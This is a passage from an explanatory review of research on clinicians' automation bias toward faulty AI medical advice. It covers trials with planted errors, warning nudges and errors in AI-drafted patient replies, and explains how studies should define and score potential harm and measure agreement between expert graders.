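In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores is about 8 to 20 points. The errors lowered scores substantially with or without statistical adjustment, but the adjusted differences are noticeably larger than the unadjusted ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points, so the size of the effect depends partly on the statistical model.

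The errors probably did more damage on the faulty cases than these averages show. The averages appear to cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on the faulty cases. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so many physicians may not have read the faulty advice. The loss among those who did could have been roughly 40 points.

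Both groups had AI, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not the net effect of AI compared with no AI. The group with planted errors still benefited from AI overall if unaided physicians would have scored 65% on these cases, but did worse than it would have alone if they would have scored 80%. A third group without AI would have provided this baseline.

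The trial also can't show whether training in AI literacy helps, because every participant had received it. It does show that 20 hours of training did not eliminate automation bias in these physicians, which matters because hospitals may hope that training alone will make human review reliable.

### Warnings beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested whether a warning could limit the damage from faulty advice. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. The physicians evaluated six cases and could again choose whether to consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time both groups received the faulty advice, but only one saw the warning.

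The warning had two parts, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. At the top of the panel, physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it can be wrong. Below that, each recommendation had a traffic light based on confidence ratings from the language models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that level but under 100%, and green if it reached 100%. Physicians also saw the rating as a number.

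The group with the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The warning probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. Physicians received the general reminder and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show whether one of them or the combination raised scores. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of physicians, and the second had no group that received only sound advice. Comparing the 7.6 points with the 14 points in the first trial therefore can't show how much of the damage the warning repaired.

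Planted errors may also make this kind of warning look more effective than it is. Other language models may easily spot a change that researchers have made to a sound recommendation, but miss a natural error because they are prone to the same mistake. One of the three models rating the advice was GPT-5.1 itself, which may be less likely to flag its own mistake than an inserted one. Researchers would need to test the traffic light on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own to find out whether it would work in practice.

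They would also need to report how the warning affects the use of good advice, since an orange light beside a correct recommendation could lead a physician to reject it.

### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task, answering messages that patients send through a portal (a secure website or app). Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* both summarise the simulation. Twenty practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained significant errors:

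- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics. Afterwards, 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

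The share of drafts sent unedited understates how often physicians missed the errors. If at least 13 physicians missed each error and no more than nine sent that draft unchanged, at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. A hospital that monitors only whether clinicians edit their drafts would count these drafts as properly reviewed.

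It is harder to say how much of this was automation bias, because the physicians did not also answer the messages unaided. The amount probably differs among the four errors. Physicians deferred to the AI if they accepted the draft's reassurance but would have recognised ketoacidosis from the child's symptoms on their own. With the vaccination error, a physician who did not know that the guidance had changed would probably have given the outdated advice anyway.

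### Errors that are too frequent

The main objection to all these experiments is that the AI output contains too many errors, since a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed so often. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the AI predictions came from the biased model. Half the recommendations were faulty in the Pakistani group with planted errors, as were four of the 18 replies to patients. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment also had too many errors.

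The objection is right about the overall harm rate. If researchers plant errors in half the drafts, readers can learn almost nothing from that rate about harm in practice. Researchers can instead report the catch rate, which is the share of faulty drafts that clinicians correct or reject. Planting more errors doesn't automatically change the catch rate.

Frequent errors could make clinicians suspicious, in which case the experiment would overstate how well they catch mistakes and understate automation bias. In a passage quoted by Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If vigilance slipped when more than a fifth of drafts were faulty, it could slip further when only one in 100 is.

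Participants may also suspect planted errors before they see any drafts. The first Pakistani trial's public entry in the AEA RCT Registry went online in April 2025, before the trial started, and mentioned "deliberately flawed diagnostic information", so anyone who looked it up would have known what to watch for. Training in how to evaluate AI output may also have made the physicians more wary. Both influences would make errors easier to catch, so they can't explain why the faulty advice did so much damage.

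Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. These clinicians caught a much larger share of errors than those in Biro and colleagues' simulation, but the tasks are too different for us to infer much from the gap about the effect of planting errors. A clinician can check an electrocardiogram reading by looking at the tracing, but has no such obvious way to check a plausible reply to a patient.

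Clinicians may also use AI drafts more selectively at work than in an experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafted replies and nearly always had to edit those they did use. This suggests that fewer faulty drafts would go out unedited than in the simulation, though the edits may not have removed the dangerous errors.

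*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of automation bias in a real-world trial with no planted errors. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians were not directly adopting the AI's content. The result is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few copied errors that might injure patients.

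Researchers could test the objection by varying the number of errors. For example, they might give one group of clinicians one faulty draft among 20 and another group five. Both groups would see one of the same faulty drafts at the same point in the sequence. If the second group catches that shared error more often, frequent errors have made them more careful. A simpler check is to look only at the first faulty draft each clinician saw, before other errors could make them suspicious. This works best when several sound drafts come first. In the Pakistani trial, where three of six recommendations were faulty and the order was random, about half the physicians in the group with errors would have met one in their first case.

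The type of error planted may matter more than the frequency. Clinicians will look vigilant if researchers plant mostly obvious mistakes and careless if they plant mostly obscure ones. To correct for this, researchers can measure a catch rate for each type of error and weight it by how often the tool makes that type. Experts have to grade a large random sample of the tool's unmodified drafts to estimate those weights.

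Suppose researchers find 20 harmful drafts per 1,000, of which 15 leave out a necessary action and five give a wrong dose. In the experiment with planted errors, clinicians catch 20% of the missing actions and 80% of the wrong doses. About 12 of the missing actions and one of the wrong doses would get through, for a total of 13 harmful answers per 1,000. If the researchers had planted equal numbers of each type and used the average catch rate of 50%, they would have estimated only 10.

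If clinicians catch fewer errors at work than in the experiment, the estimate of 13 would be too low, but by at most seven. Even clinicians who accepted every draft would pass on only the 20 errors the tool made.

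## Defining and scaling harm

The estimate of 13 harmful answers per 1,000 depends on what graders count as harmful. If researchers ask only whether an answer could hurt the patient, one grader may count an upset stomach, another may count only lasting injury, and a third may assume a pharmacist would catch the mistake. Researchers have to specify what kind of harm counts, how severe it must be, and whether graders should rate the whole answer or each action it recommends.

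### Potential and observed harm

Observed harm is injury a patient has suffered, while potential harm is injury that could follow if someone acted on an answer. Studies that use written cases can measure only potential harm, because no patient receives the care.

Most official harm scales rate observed harm, since safety agencies wrote them for incident reports. They can give a low rating to a dangerous error that somebody caught in time. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes a receptionist who issued a prescription for one tablet twice a day instead of once a day. The pharmacist knew the patient and corrected it, so the paper's scale records no harm. A grader rating potential harm would consider what the double dose could have done.

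Researchers who borrow one of these scales therefore need to reword it. Oregon PSC's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, part of a state reporting form, measures the harm that remains after staff discover the incident and try to limit the damage. In a study of automation bias, that wording would make a clinician's error seem less harmful because other people caught it. It is better to tell graders to assume that the patient's care follows the answer exactly and that nobody corrects it.

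### Two scales for severity

Two widely used harm scales come from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). *The International Classification for Patient Safety* (WHO, 2009) defines five degrees of harm, from none to death. LOINC, a catalogue of standard codes for health data, lists AHRQ's definitions.

| Level | WHO | AHRQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild symptoms or short-term loss of function, needing little or no treatment | Minimal symptoms or loss of function, or injury limited to extra treatment, monitoring or a longer hospital stay |
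| Moderate | Needs further treatment or a longer hospital stay, or causes long-term harm | Reduces function or quality of life, but less than severe harm does |
| Severe | Needs life-saving or major treatment, shortens life, or causes major long-term harm | Interferes significantly with function or quality of life |
| Death | The incident probably caused death or brought it forward | The patient is dead at the time of assessment |

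The same injury can get different ratings on the WHO and AHRQ scales. An error whose only effect is two extra days in hospital causes moderate harm on the WHO scale but mild harm on the AHRQ scale. AHRQ also counts psychological injury, while WHO's levels, according to Cooper and colleagues, cover only physical health. A study that reports "moderate harm or worse" therefore has to name its scale, and its harm rate isn't comparable with one from a study that used the other scale.

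WHO acknowledges that its harm levels mix severity with duration. AHRQ (2012) separated the two when it revised its reporting forms, adding a question about whether the harm would last a year or more. The extra question helps with cases that are hard to place on a single scale, such as a week of violent vomiting or permanent numbness in a fingertip.

Cooper and colleagues' version of the WHO harm scale may suit studies of generalists better than the original, which is based mostly on hospital research. They reviewed 21 ways of classifying harm in primary care and wrote a scale that includes psychological harm and distinguishes between kinds of hospital admission. On their scale, a few hours of observation in an emergency department is moderate harm, and a stay in intensive care is severe harm.

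People can apply the same careful definitions differently. AHRQ PSNet (2015) summarises a study in which nurses used AHRQ's definitions to rate several error scenarios and agreed relatively poorly. Graders need examples from the kind of case they will rate, as well as definitions.

### Severity and likelihood

A severity scale does not measure how often harm occurs, so some researchers also ask how likely it is. In *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024), three physicians rated each answer's potential harm on a five-point scale, from no harm to death or life-threatening injury, and rated the likelihood of harm separately. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used three levels each for severity and likelihood, and combined severe harm and death into one level.

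*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses seven levels for each and gives an example for every level of likelihood. The examples should help graders apply the scale consistently, but some describe a type of advice instead of a probability. "Virtually certain" harm, for instance, is illustrated by advice to stop taking prescribed medication immediately. That could be disastrous for someone taking a blood thinner after a clot, but would make little difference to someone taking a vitamin tablet.

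Multiplying a severity rating by a likelihood rating can give very different harms the same score. On two seven-point scales, a negligible chance of death (7 × 1) would equal a near-certain trivial inconvenience (1 × 7). *HealMed* (2026) instead asks graders for a single five-point rating that covers both severity and likelihood, but its levels overlap. The best level covers a very low likelihood of harm and the worst covers possible death, so advice with a tiny risk of death fits both.

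Researchers should also say whether "likelihood" means the chance of injury if the patient receives the recommended care or the chance that anyone follows the recommendation. Only the first belongs in a harm rating of a clinician's final answer, because the study already measures whether the clinician followed the draft.

### Rating the whole answer or each action

Giving the whole answer one rating is quick and works with any text. It also lets graders notice combinations, such as two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. But nothing reminds graders to look for omissions, and the rating doesn't identify which part of the answer would cause the harm.

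Rating each recommended action takes more work but lets researchers trace a harmful recommendation back to the draft. Lopez and colleagues did this in their simulations, where clinicians gave each misleading next step a WHO severity level and a short written reason.

Researchers then need a rule for combining the ratings. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) uses a language model to check each answer for six categories of risky statement, and scores the answer by its worst category. This rule suits a harm rate because one lethal recommendation is enough to make an answer dangerous. But an answer with one severe error gets the same score as an answer with five, so the study also counts how many categories are present.

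### How NOHARM rates actions

In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues rated individual actions before grading any answers. They asked eight language models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each of 100 cases, which produced 17,278 suggestions. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action for its medical effect on the patient, ignoring cost.

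The nine-point rating scale comes from the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, developed in the 1980s to measure the overuse and underuse of medical procedures. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) defines a procedure as appropriate if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing. A rating of 1 means the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the rater can't judge.

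Wu and colleagues added the WHO's definitions of severity, so a rating further from 5 means more severe harm from getting that action wrong.

| Rating | Judgment of the action | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe if missing |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate if missing |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild if missing |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No severity level |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild if done |
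| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate if done |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe if done |

NOHARM uses one scale to rate both whether an action is appropriate and whether it is necessary, which changes what a high rating means. In the original method, an action can be appropriate without being necessary, for example because its benefit is certain but small. Fitch and colleagues rate necessity separately, by a stricter standard that requires, among other things, that not offering the procedure would be improper care. NOHARM may therefore count the absence of an optional action as harm. The effect is probably small, because an optional action should get a 7 at most and the score gives little weight to mild harm.

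Wu and colleagues count an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If two gave an action a 9 and the third gave it an 8, omitting it counts as moderate harm. The most lenient physician therefore sets the level. Fitch and colleagues instead classify actions by the panel's median rating, which would be 9 in this example. Wu and colleagues' rule guards against one alarmist rater, but it can also downgrade a real danger that one of the three underestimated.

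### From ratings to a score

Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Appropriate actions have the same weights, based on how much harm omitting them would cause. Uncertain actions get one-third of the weight.

The severity-weighted F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of an answer's weighted actions that were appropriate, so wrong actions lower it. Recall is the share of the case's appropriate actions, again by weight, that the answer included, so missing actions lower it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. Suppose G is the total weight of the appropriate actions in an answer, W that of its wrong actions and M that of its missing ones. Leaving uncertain actions aside:

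- Precision = G / (G + W)
- Recall = G / (G + M)
- F1 = 2G / (2G + W + M)

The last line follows from the first two, and it shows that wrong and missing actions of the same severity lower the score equally.

In an invented case, a 66-year-old man with advanced kidney disease and a history of gout wakes with a fever and a hot, swollen, very painful knee. The cause could be gout again or an infection that destroys the joint within days. Ibuprofen could badly damage his kidneys.

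| Action | Three ratings | Potential harm | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send him to hospital today to have fluid from the knee tested | 9, 9, 9 | Severe if missing | 24 | No | Yes |
| Order blood tests today | 8, 8, 9 | Moderate if missing | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Advise rest and ice | 7, 7, 7 | Mild if missing | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Start ibuprofen | 1, 1, 2 | Moderate if done | 8 | No | Yes |

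Answer 1 has appropriate actions worth 9 points, a missing action worth 24 and no wrong actions. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 27% (9 out of 33) and its F1 is 43%. Answer 2 has all 33 points for appropriate actions and a wrong action worth 8. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 89%. Only Answer 1 counts as severely harmful.

A small disagreement could change the result for Answer 2. If the third physician had rated ibuprofen 1 instead of 2, its weight would triple, and the answer would count as severely harmful too, though the answer's F1 would still be 73%.

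An answer gets half credit for an action it only partly covers, such as the right drug with a different dose or duration. Half credit is reasonable for a course of antibiotics that is a day too short, but far too generous for a tenfold overdose, unless the rubric lists the overdose as a separate harmful action. Precision also counts only actions on the list, so a dangerous action that nobody anticipated doesn't affect it. Researchers who plant errors should include each one in the rubric and ask graders whether the answer contains any other danger.

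### Harm from missing actions

More than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made in NOHARM were missing actions. Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI system.

Some of that 80% reflects the make-up of the rubric. If a case has many essential actions and few very dangerous ones, most severe errors will be omissions, whoever writes the answer. In an earlier version of the study, omissions accounted for about 77% of the AI systems' severe errors, compared with 64% for a program that chose actions at random. The systems' share was higher than chance would predict, but by much less than the 80% suggests on its own.

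*IatroBench* (2026), which scores harm from missing and wrong actions separately, found a similar pattern. All six language models it tested had higher average harm scores for missing actions than for wrong ones. For GPT-5.2, the averages were 1.13 and 0.09, respectively. However, the benchmark's purpose was to look for omissions, and another language model produced its main scores.

A study that counts only wrong actions would find no harm in an answer that recommended nothing. It would also rate Answer 1 (above) as safer than Answer 2. If an AI draft left out the hospital visit and a clinician copied the draft, such a study would record no harm from over-deference.

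A study that counts only wrong actions could even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose unaided clinicians make 50 severe errors, of which 40 are missing actions and ten are wrong actions. With AI drafts they make 60, of which 54 are missing actions and six are wrong actions. Severe wrong actions fell by 40%, but severe errors overall rose by 20%. Unaided clinicians may well make a different mix of errors from AI systems, but clinicians who defer to a draft will take on the draft's mix.

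Counting only missing actions would be just as misleading, because it would reward clinicians for recommending as many tests and drugs as possible. In the earlier version of NOHARM, AI systems scored best for safety when they were moderately selective, and worse when they recommended very many or very few actions.

### Objections to scoring harm this way

Wu and colleagues set NOHARM's weights by trying many combinations and choosing the lowest at which small changes barely affected the ranking of AI systems. The order of the systems therefore doesn't depend on the exact weights. But the weights don't come from data on patient outcomes, and the procedure doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Outcome data alone couldn't establish how many mild harms equal a severe one, since that is partly a question of values.

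But researchers studying clinicians need to measure the size of a difference as well as its direction, and the size can depend heavily on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the two answers about the knee would have F1 scores of 67% and 86%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 46 points to 19. They should therefore recalculate the score with several sets of weights, and also report the harm rate at each level of severity, which doesn't depend on weights.

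Another objection is that the score penalises brief answers for what they leave implicit, as it often did with the physicians' plans in the randomised study. Wu and colleagues checked whether long answers had an advantage by lowering the recall of unusually long ones, and the ranking of AI systems hardly changed. This supports comparisons between AI systems but doesn't show whether graders understood what terse physicians meant.

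This matters for automation bias because an AI draft usually states every step. Clinicians who paste it into their answers will seem to omit less than unaided clinicians, even if both groups would have treated the patient identically. To reduce this problem, researchers can ask both groups to write down every action they would take, including routine ones, and tell graders to credit steps that an answer clearly implies. They can also repeat the analysis with counselling and follow-up items excluded.

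Potential harm graded on a rubric is not the rate at which patients get hurt, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures that way. Because their cases came from consultations with specialists, doing nothing was probably riskier than it would be at a routine appointment. The 37% figure also depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. It was about 29% in the earlier version, with the same number of cases and expert ratings.

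A comparison between arms can still be informative, because both arms answer the same cases and graders use the same rubric. If later checks by pharmacists, nurses and patients catch the same share of errors from each arm, the relative difference should carry over to practice. Those shares may differ if the arms make different kinds of error. For example, a pharmacist has a good chance of noticing an overdose on a prescription, but will probably never learn that a clinician should have sent the patient to hospital.

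## Checking whether expert graders agree

Experts often disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, and their errors can hide a real difference between the arms. Researchers therefore ask at least two experts to grade the same answers independently, then measure how often they agree. When serious harm is rare, overall agreement can be high even if the graders disagree about the few dangerous answers, because they agree about nearly all the harmless ones.

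### Measures of agreement

Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 answers and decide whether each could cause severe harm.

| | Grader B: severe | Grader B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: severe | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Grader A: not severe | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Graders A and B agree on 960 answers, so their percentage agreement is 96%. It would also be 96% if Grader B had called nothing severe, because Grader A called 960 answers not severe.

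Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Each grader called 4% of answers severe. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 92% of answers, nearly always by both calling the answer harmless.

- Chance agreement = (0.04 × 0.04) + (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.9232
- Kappa = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If Grader B had called nothing severe, kappa would be 0.

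For a study of harm, agreement on the severe cases is easier to interpret. When one grader calls an answer severe, the other agrees 50% of the time, compared with 98% when one grader clears an answer.

Kappa also depends on how common harm is. If the graders had both called 480 answers severe and both cleared 480, their percentage agreement would still be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes a paradox in which kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category. Equally skilled graders can therefore have a much lower kappa when severe answers are rare. If two graders each independently catch 70% of severe answers and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, their kappa would be about 0.45 when half the answers are severe, and about 0.19 when 3% are. Researchers therefore can't assume that a kappa from training cases, many of them dangerous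 by design, will hold in the study.

Critics also object that kappa estimates chance agreement by assuming raters are always guessing, which they consider unrealistic, according to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*. One alternative, AC1, stays high when one category is rare. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, AC1 was very close to the percentage agreement in an example where raters agreed only on cases in one category. For the 1,000 answers above, it would be 0.96. AC1 is a poor choice for studying harm because it hides the disagreement about severe cases. Whichever statistic researchers prefer, they should publish all four counts so that readers can calculate the others.

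Weighted kappa measures agreement on scales with ordered levels and gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe), a disagreement between moderate and severe counts one-third as much as a disagreement between none and severe. This is reasonable for judging the scale as a whole. But if a study reports only the rate of severe harm, graders who regularly confuse moderate with severe could have a good weighted kappa and an unreliable harm rate. Researchers should also calculate agreement at the threshold they plan to report.

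The intraclass correlation is more common for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or random inconsistency. It can also be low when harm is rare, because if nearly every answer deserves a zero, even small disagreements make up much of the variation.

The average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if r is 0.35, the average of three graders' ratings has a reliability of about 0.62.

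### How well reviewers agree about harm in medical records

Patient-safety researchers have long asked clinicians to read medical records and judge whether care injured the patient and if the injury was preventable. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of hospital patients. Kappa for a single review ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events (injuries from medical care) and from 0.10 to 0.50 for preventable deaths. They estimate that with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of the same case before relying on the verdict to impose sanctions or change procedures. That many reviews would give a reliability of about 0.8 to 0.9 by the formula above.

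Adjusting for strict and lenient graders would remove only a small part of the noise in their ratings. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed how 22 UK hospital specialists rated the preventability of 191 patients' deaths from their records. The intraclass correlation was 0.27, so only 27% of the variation reflected how preventable the deaths were. Another 14% came from differences in strictness between reviewers, and 58% came from inconsistency and from reviewers reacting differently to particular cases.

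Expert graders can differ widely in strictness. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 US and Canadian physicians judged the same 319 poor outcomes after hospital discharge. One physician attributed 7% of them to medical care, while another attributed 68%. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. All 30 agreed that seven outcomes were not adverse events, but they did not unanimously call any outcome an adverse event. Neither years since graduation nor experience of reviewing records predicted a physician's ratings.

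Reviewers also tend to agree less about finer distinctions. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, kappa was 0.53 to 0.55 for whether an event was preventable at all, but only 0.30 to 0.40 for whether it was "definitely" or "probably" preventable. Reliability was nearly the same for all three assessment methods the researchers tried.

A clear definition may matter more than the choice of questionnaire. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a Dutch hospital committee review 50 records a second time without seeing its first verdicts. Kappa was 0.64 for whether there had been an adverse event but 0.32 for whether it was preventable. The researchers think the lower agreement may be due to the lack of a good definition of preventability.

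*Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, one Dutch study, reports a more encouraging kappa of 0.63 for severity of harm. Graders in a study of AI drafts also have an easier task in some ways, because they read a short case and don't have to work out what caused a past injury. But the older evidence is poor enough that researchers should measure agreement in their own study instead of assuming it.

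### How grading errors hide a difference

Suppose the true rate of severe harm is 3% in the unaided arm and 5% in the assisted arm. One grader reads each answer. The grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers that they catch) is 70%, and their specificity (the share of harmless answers that they clear) is 95%. The reported rates would be:

- Unaided arm: (3% × 0.70) + (97% × 0.05) = about 7.0%
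- Assisted arm: (5% × 0.70) + (95% × 0.05) = about 8.3%

The true rate is two-thirds higher in the assisted arm, but the reported rate is only about a fifth higher. Most flagged answers in both arms are false alarms, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones.

Using three graders helps, as long as they make their mistakes independently. The result depends on how many of them must call an answer harmful for it to count as harmful.

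| Rule | Unaided arm | Assisted arm | Assisted rate divided by unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| One grader | 7.0% | 8.3% | 1.2 |
| At least two of three graders | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5 |
| All three graders | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.7 |

Requiring all three graders to agree restores the ratio of harmful answers between the arms because it removes almost every false alarm, but it also discards about two-thirds of the truly harmful answers. With 1,000 answers in each arm, the study would compare about 10 harmful answers with 17, instead of 30 with 50, so it would need a much larger sample to rule out chance. A majority rule keeps more of the harmful answers but leaves some false alarms.

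The majority rule works well here because these invented graders have high specificity. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that, with the unreliable judgments typical of record review, a majority of three reviewers could overestimate the rate of preventable deaths by 50% to 100%. They warn that overestimation is generally substantial when the true rate is below 20% and researchers don't adjust for measurement error. In a 2016 study by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of the UK reviews. After adjusting for reviewers' inconsistency, the researchers estimated that less than 1% of deaths were probably or definitely preventable.

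The number of graders needed depends on how common harm is. Forster and colleagues didn't know for certain which of their cases were adverse events, so they used latent class analysis, which infers the likely truth from the pattern of ratings. They estimated that reviewers had an average sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 83%, and concluded that all three of three reviewers had to agree for 95% certainty. But they also estimated that nearly half of those cases were adverse events. If only 3% of answers were harmful, a unanimous verdict of harm from three such reviewers would be right only about 62% of the time.

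All these calculations assume that graders make mistakes independently, but real graders often make the same ones. Some cases are hard for everyone, and graders may have trained in the same hospitals or learned the same outdated guideline. They may also be biased by the same information. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, every reviewer knew that the patient had died, which may have made them more inclined to blame an error in care.

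Adding graders doesn't fix mistakes they all make. Suppose 1% of harmless answers look dangerous to every grader, perhaps because they recommend an acceptable but unfamiliar drug. Even if all three graders have to agree, the reported rates in the example rise to about 2.0% and 2.7%, and the assisted rate is only a third higher than the unaided one. If none of the graders knows about a drug interaction, another grader who doesn't know about it won't catch it either. It is better to choose graders from different institutions and include a relevant specialist, such as a pharmacist for drug errors.

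### Agreement in NOHARM

Wu and colleagues report high agreement for NOHARM, but their figures measure two different things. The first is physicians' agreement when rating possible actions on the nine-point scale. For 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, all three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7 to 9. For 84%, all three ratings were identical, or two matched and the third was one point away.

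This is good evidence that the physicians agreed about what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed about severity. If three physicians agreed that every action was appropriate but picked 7, 8 or 9 (mild, moderate or severe harm if missing) at random, their ratings would always fall within the accepted range. They would also meet the stricter standard about 56% of the time, so 84% does suggest some real agreement about severity. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of severe harm are "inherently noisy", and they require unanimity for that reason.

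Wu and colleagues' other figures measure agreement on whether an answer contained a given action. Three physicians labeled 1,410 combinations of answer and action, and the average linear-weighted kappa between them was 0.784. Between the physicians and the automated grader, it was 0.804, so the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. They cite this kappa in support of their severity ratings, but matching an answer to a list of actions is a different task from judging how much harm an omission could cause.

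An automated grader is well suited to the matching. Checking the randomised study's 606 plans against about 42 possible actions each took roughly 25,000 judgments. Few experts would have time for that, and those who did would tire. An automated grader can also regrade every answer when researchers correct the rubric.

The software can't replace the experts who decide which actions are dangerous and spot dangers missing from the list. A kappa of 0.8 also doesn't rule out a consistent bias. For example, the software is strict about implied actions, which penalises terse answers.

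A language model may also give higher grades to answers written in its own style. Wu and colleagues tested for this by using several models as graders, and OpenAI's systems still scored highest when Claude and Gemini did the grading. In a study of AI drafts, researchers should avoid using the same model to write the drafts and grade the answers. They should also have physicians check a random sample of grades from each arm, and report agreement separately for the two arms. Running the same software three times doesn't provide three independent graders, because it may repeat the same mistake each time.

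### Graders can accept too much

Expert graders can miss errors in AI text for the same reasons as the clinicians they grade. Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, asked five senior cardiac surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 difficult cases. The surgeons didn't know which model wrote each answer. They gave yes-or-no ratings on ten criteria, including patient safety and whether the answer avoided made-up information. They then saw reference answers by three other senior surgeons and could revise their ratings.

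They changed 7.57% of all ratings from positive to negative and 2.59% from negative to positive. On the five most heavily weighted criteria, which included patient safety, the figures were 10.16% and 3.68%. Leon and colleagues call a change from positive to negative overacceptance, meaning that the surgeon had endorsed a flawed answer.

In one case, five models were asked what size of ring to use to repair a heart valve. Four recommended 30 to 32 mm, while the reference answer was 36 to 38 mm. Their step-by-step reasoning made the wrong size look credible. In another case, a patient was deteriorating after a Fontan procedure, an operation that sends blood to the lungs without a pumping chamber. The reference answer was to give fluids, but GPT-4 recommended a diuretic, which removes fluid and could have caused the patient's circulation to collapse. This dangerous advice was easy to miss because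 the rest of GPT-4's analysis was largely correct.

The study provides some evidence that experts overrate AI answers when they have nothing to compare them with, but the gap between 7.57% and 2.59% makes this tendency look stronger than it is, because the surgeons' first ratings were mostly positive and so there were more positive ratings to revise. If three-quarters were positive, which fits the reported averages, the surgeons revised about 10% of their positive ratings and about 10% of their negative ones. Overall, the answers still looked better on first reading than on second.

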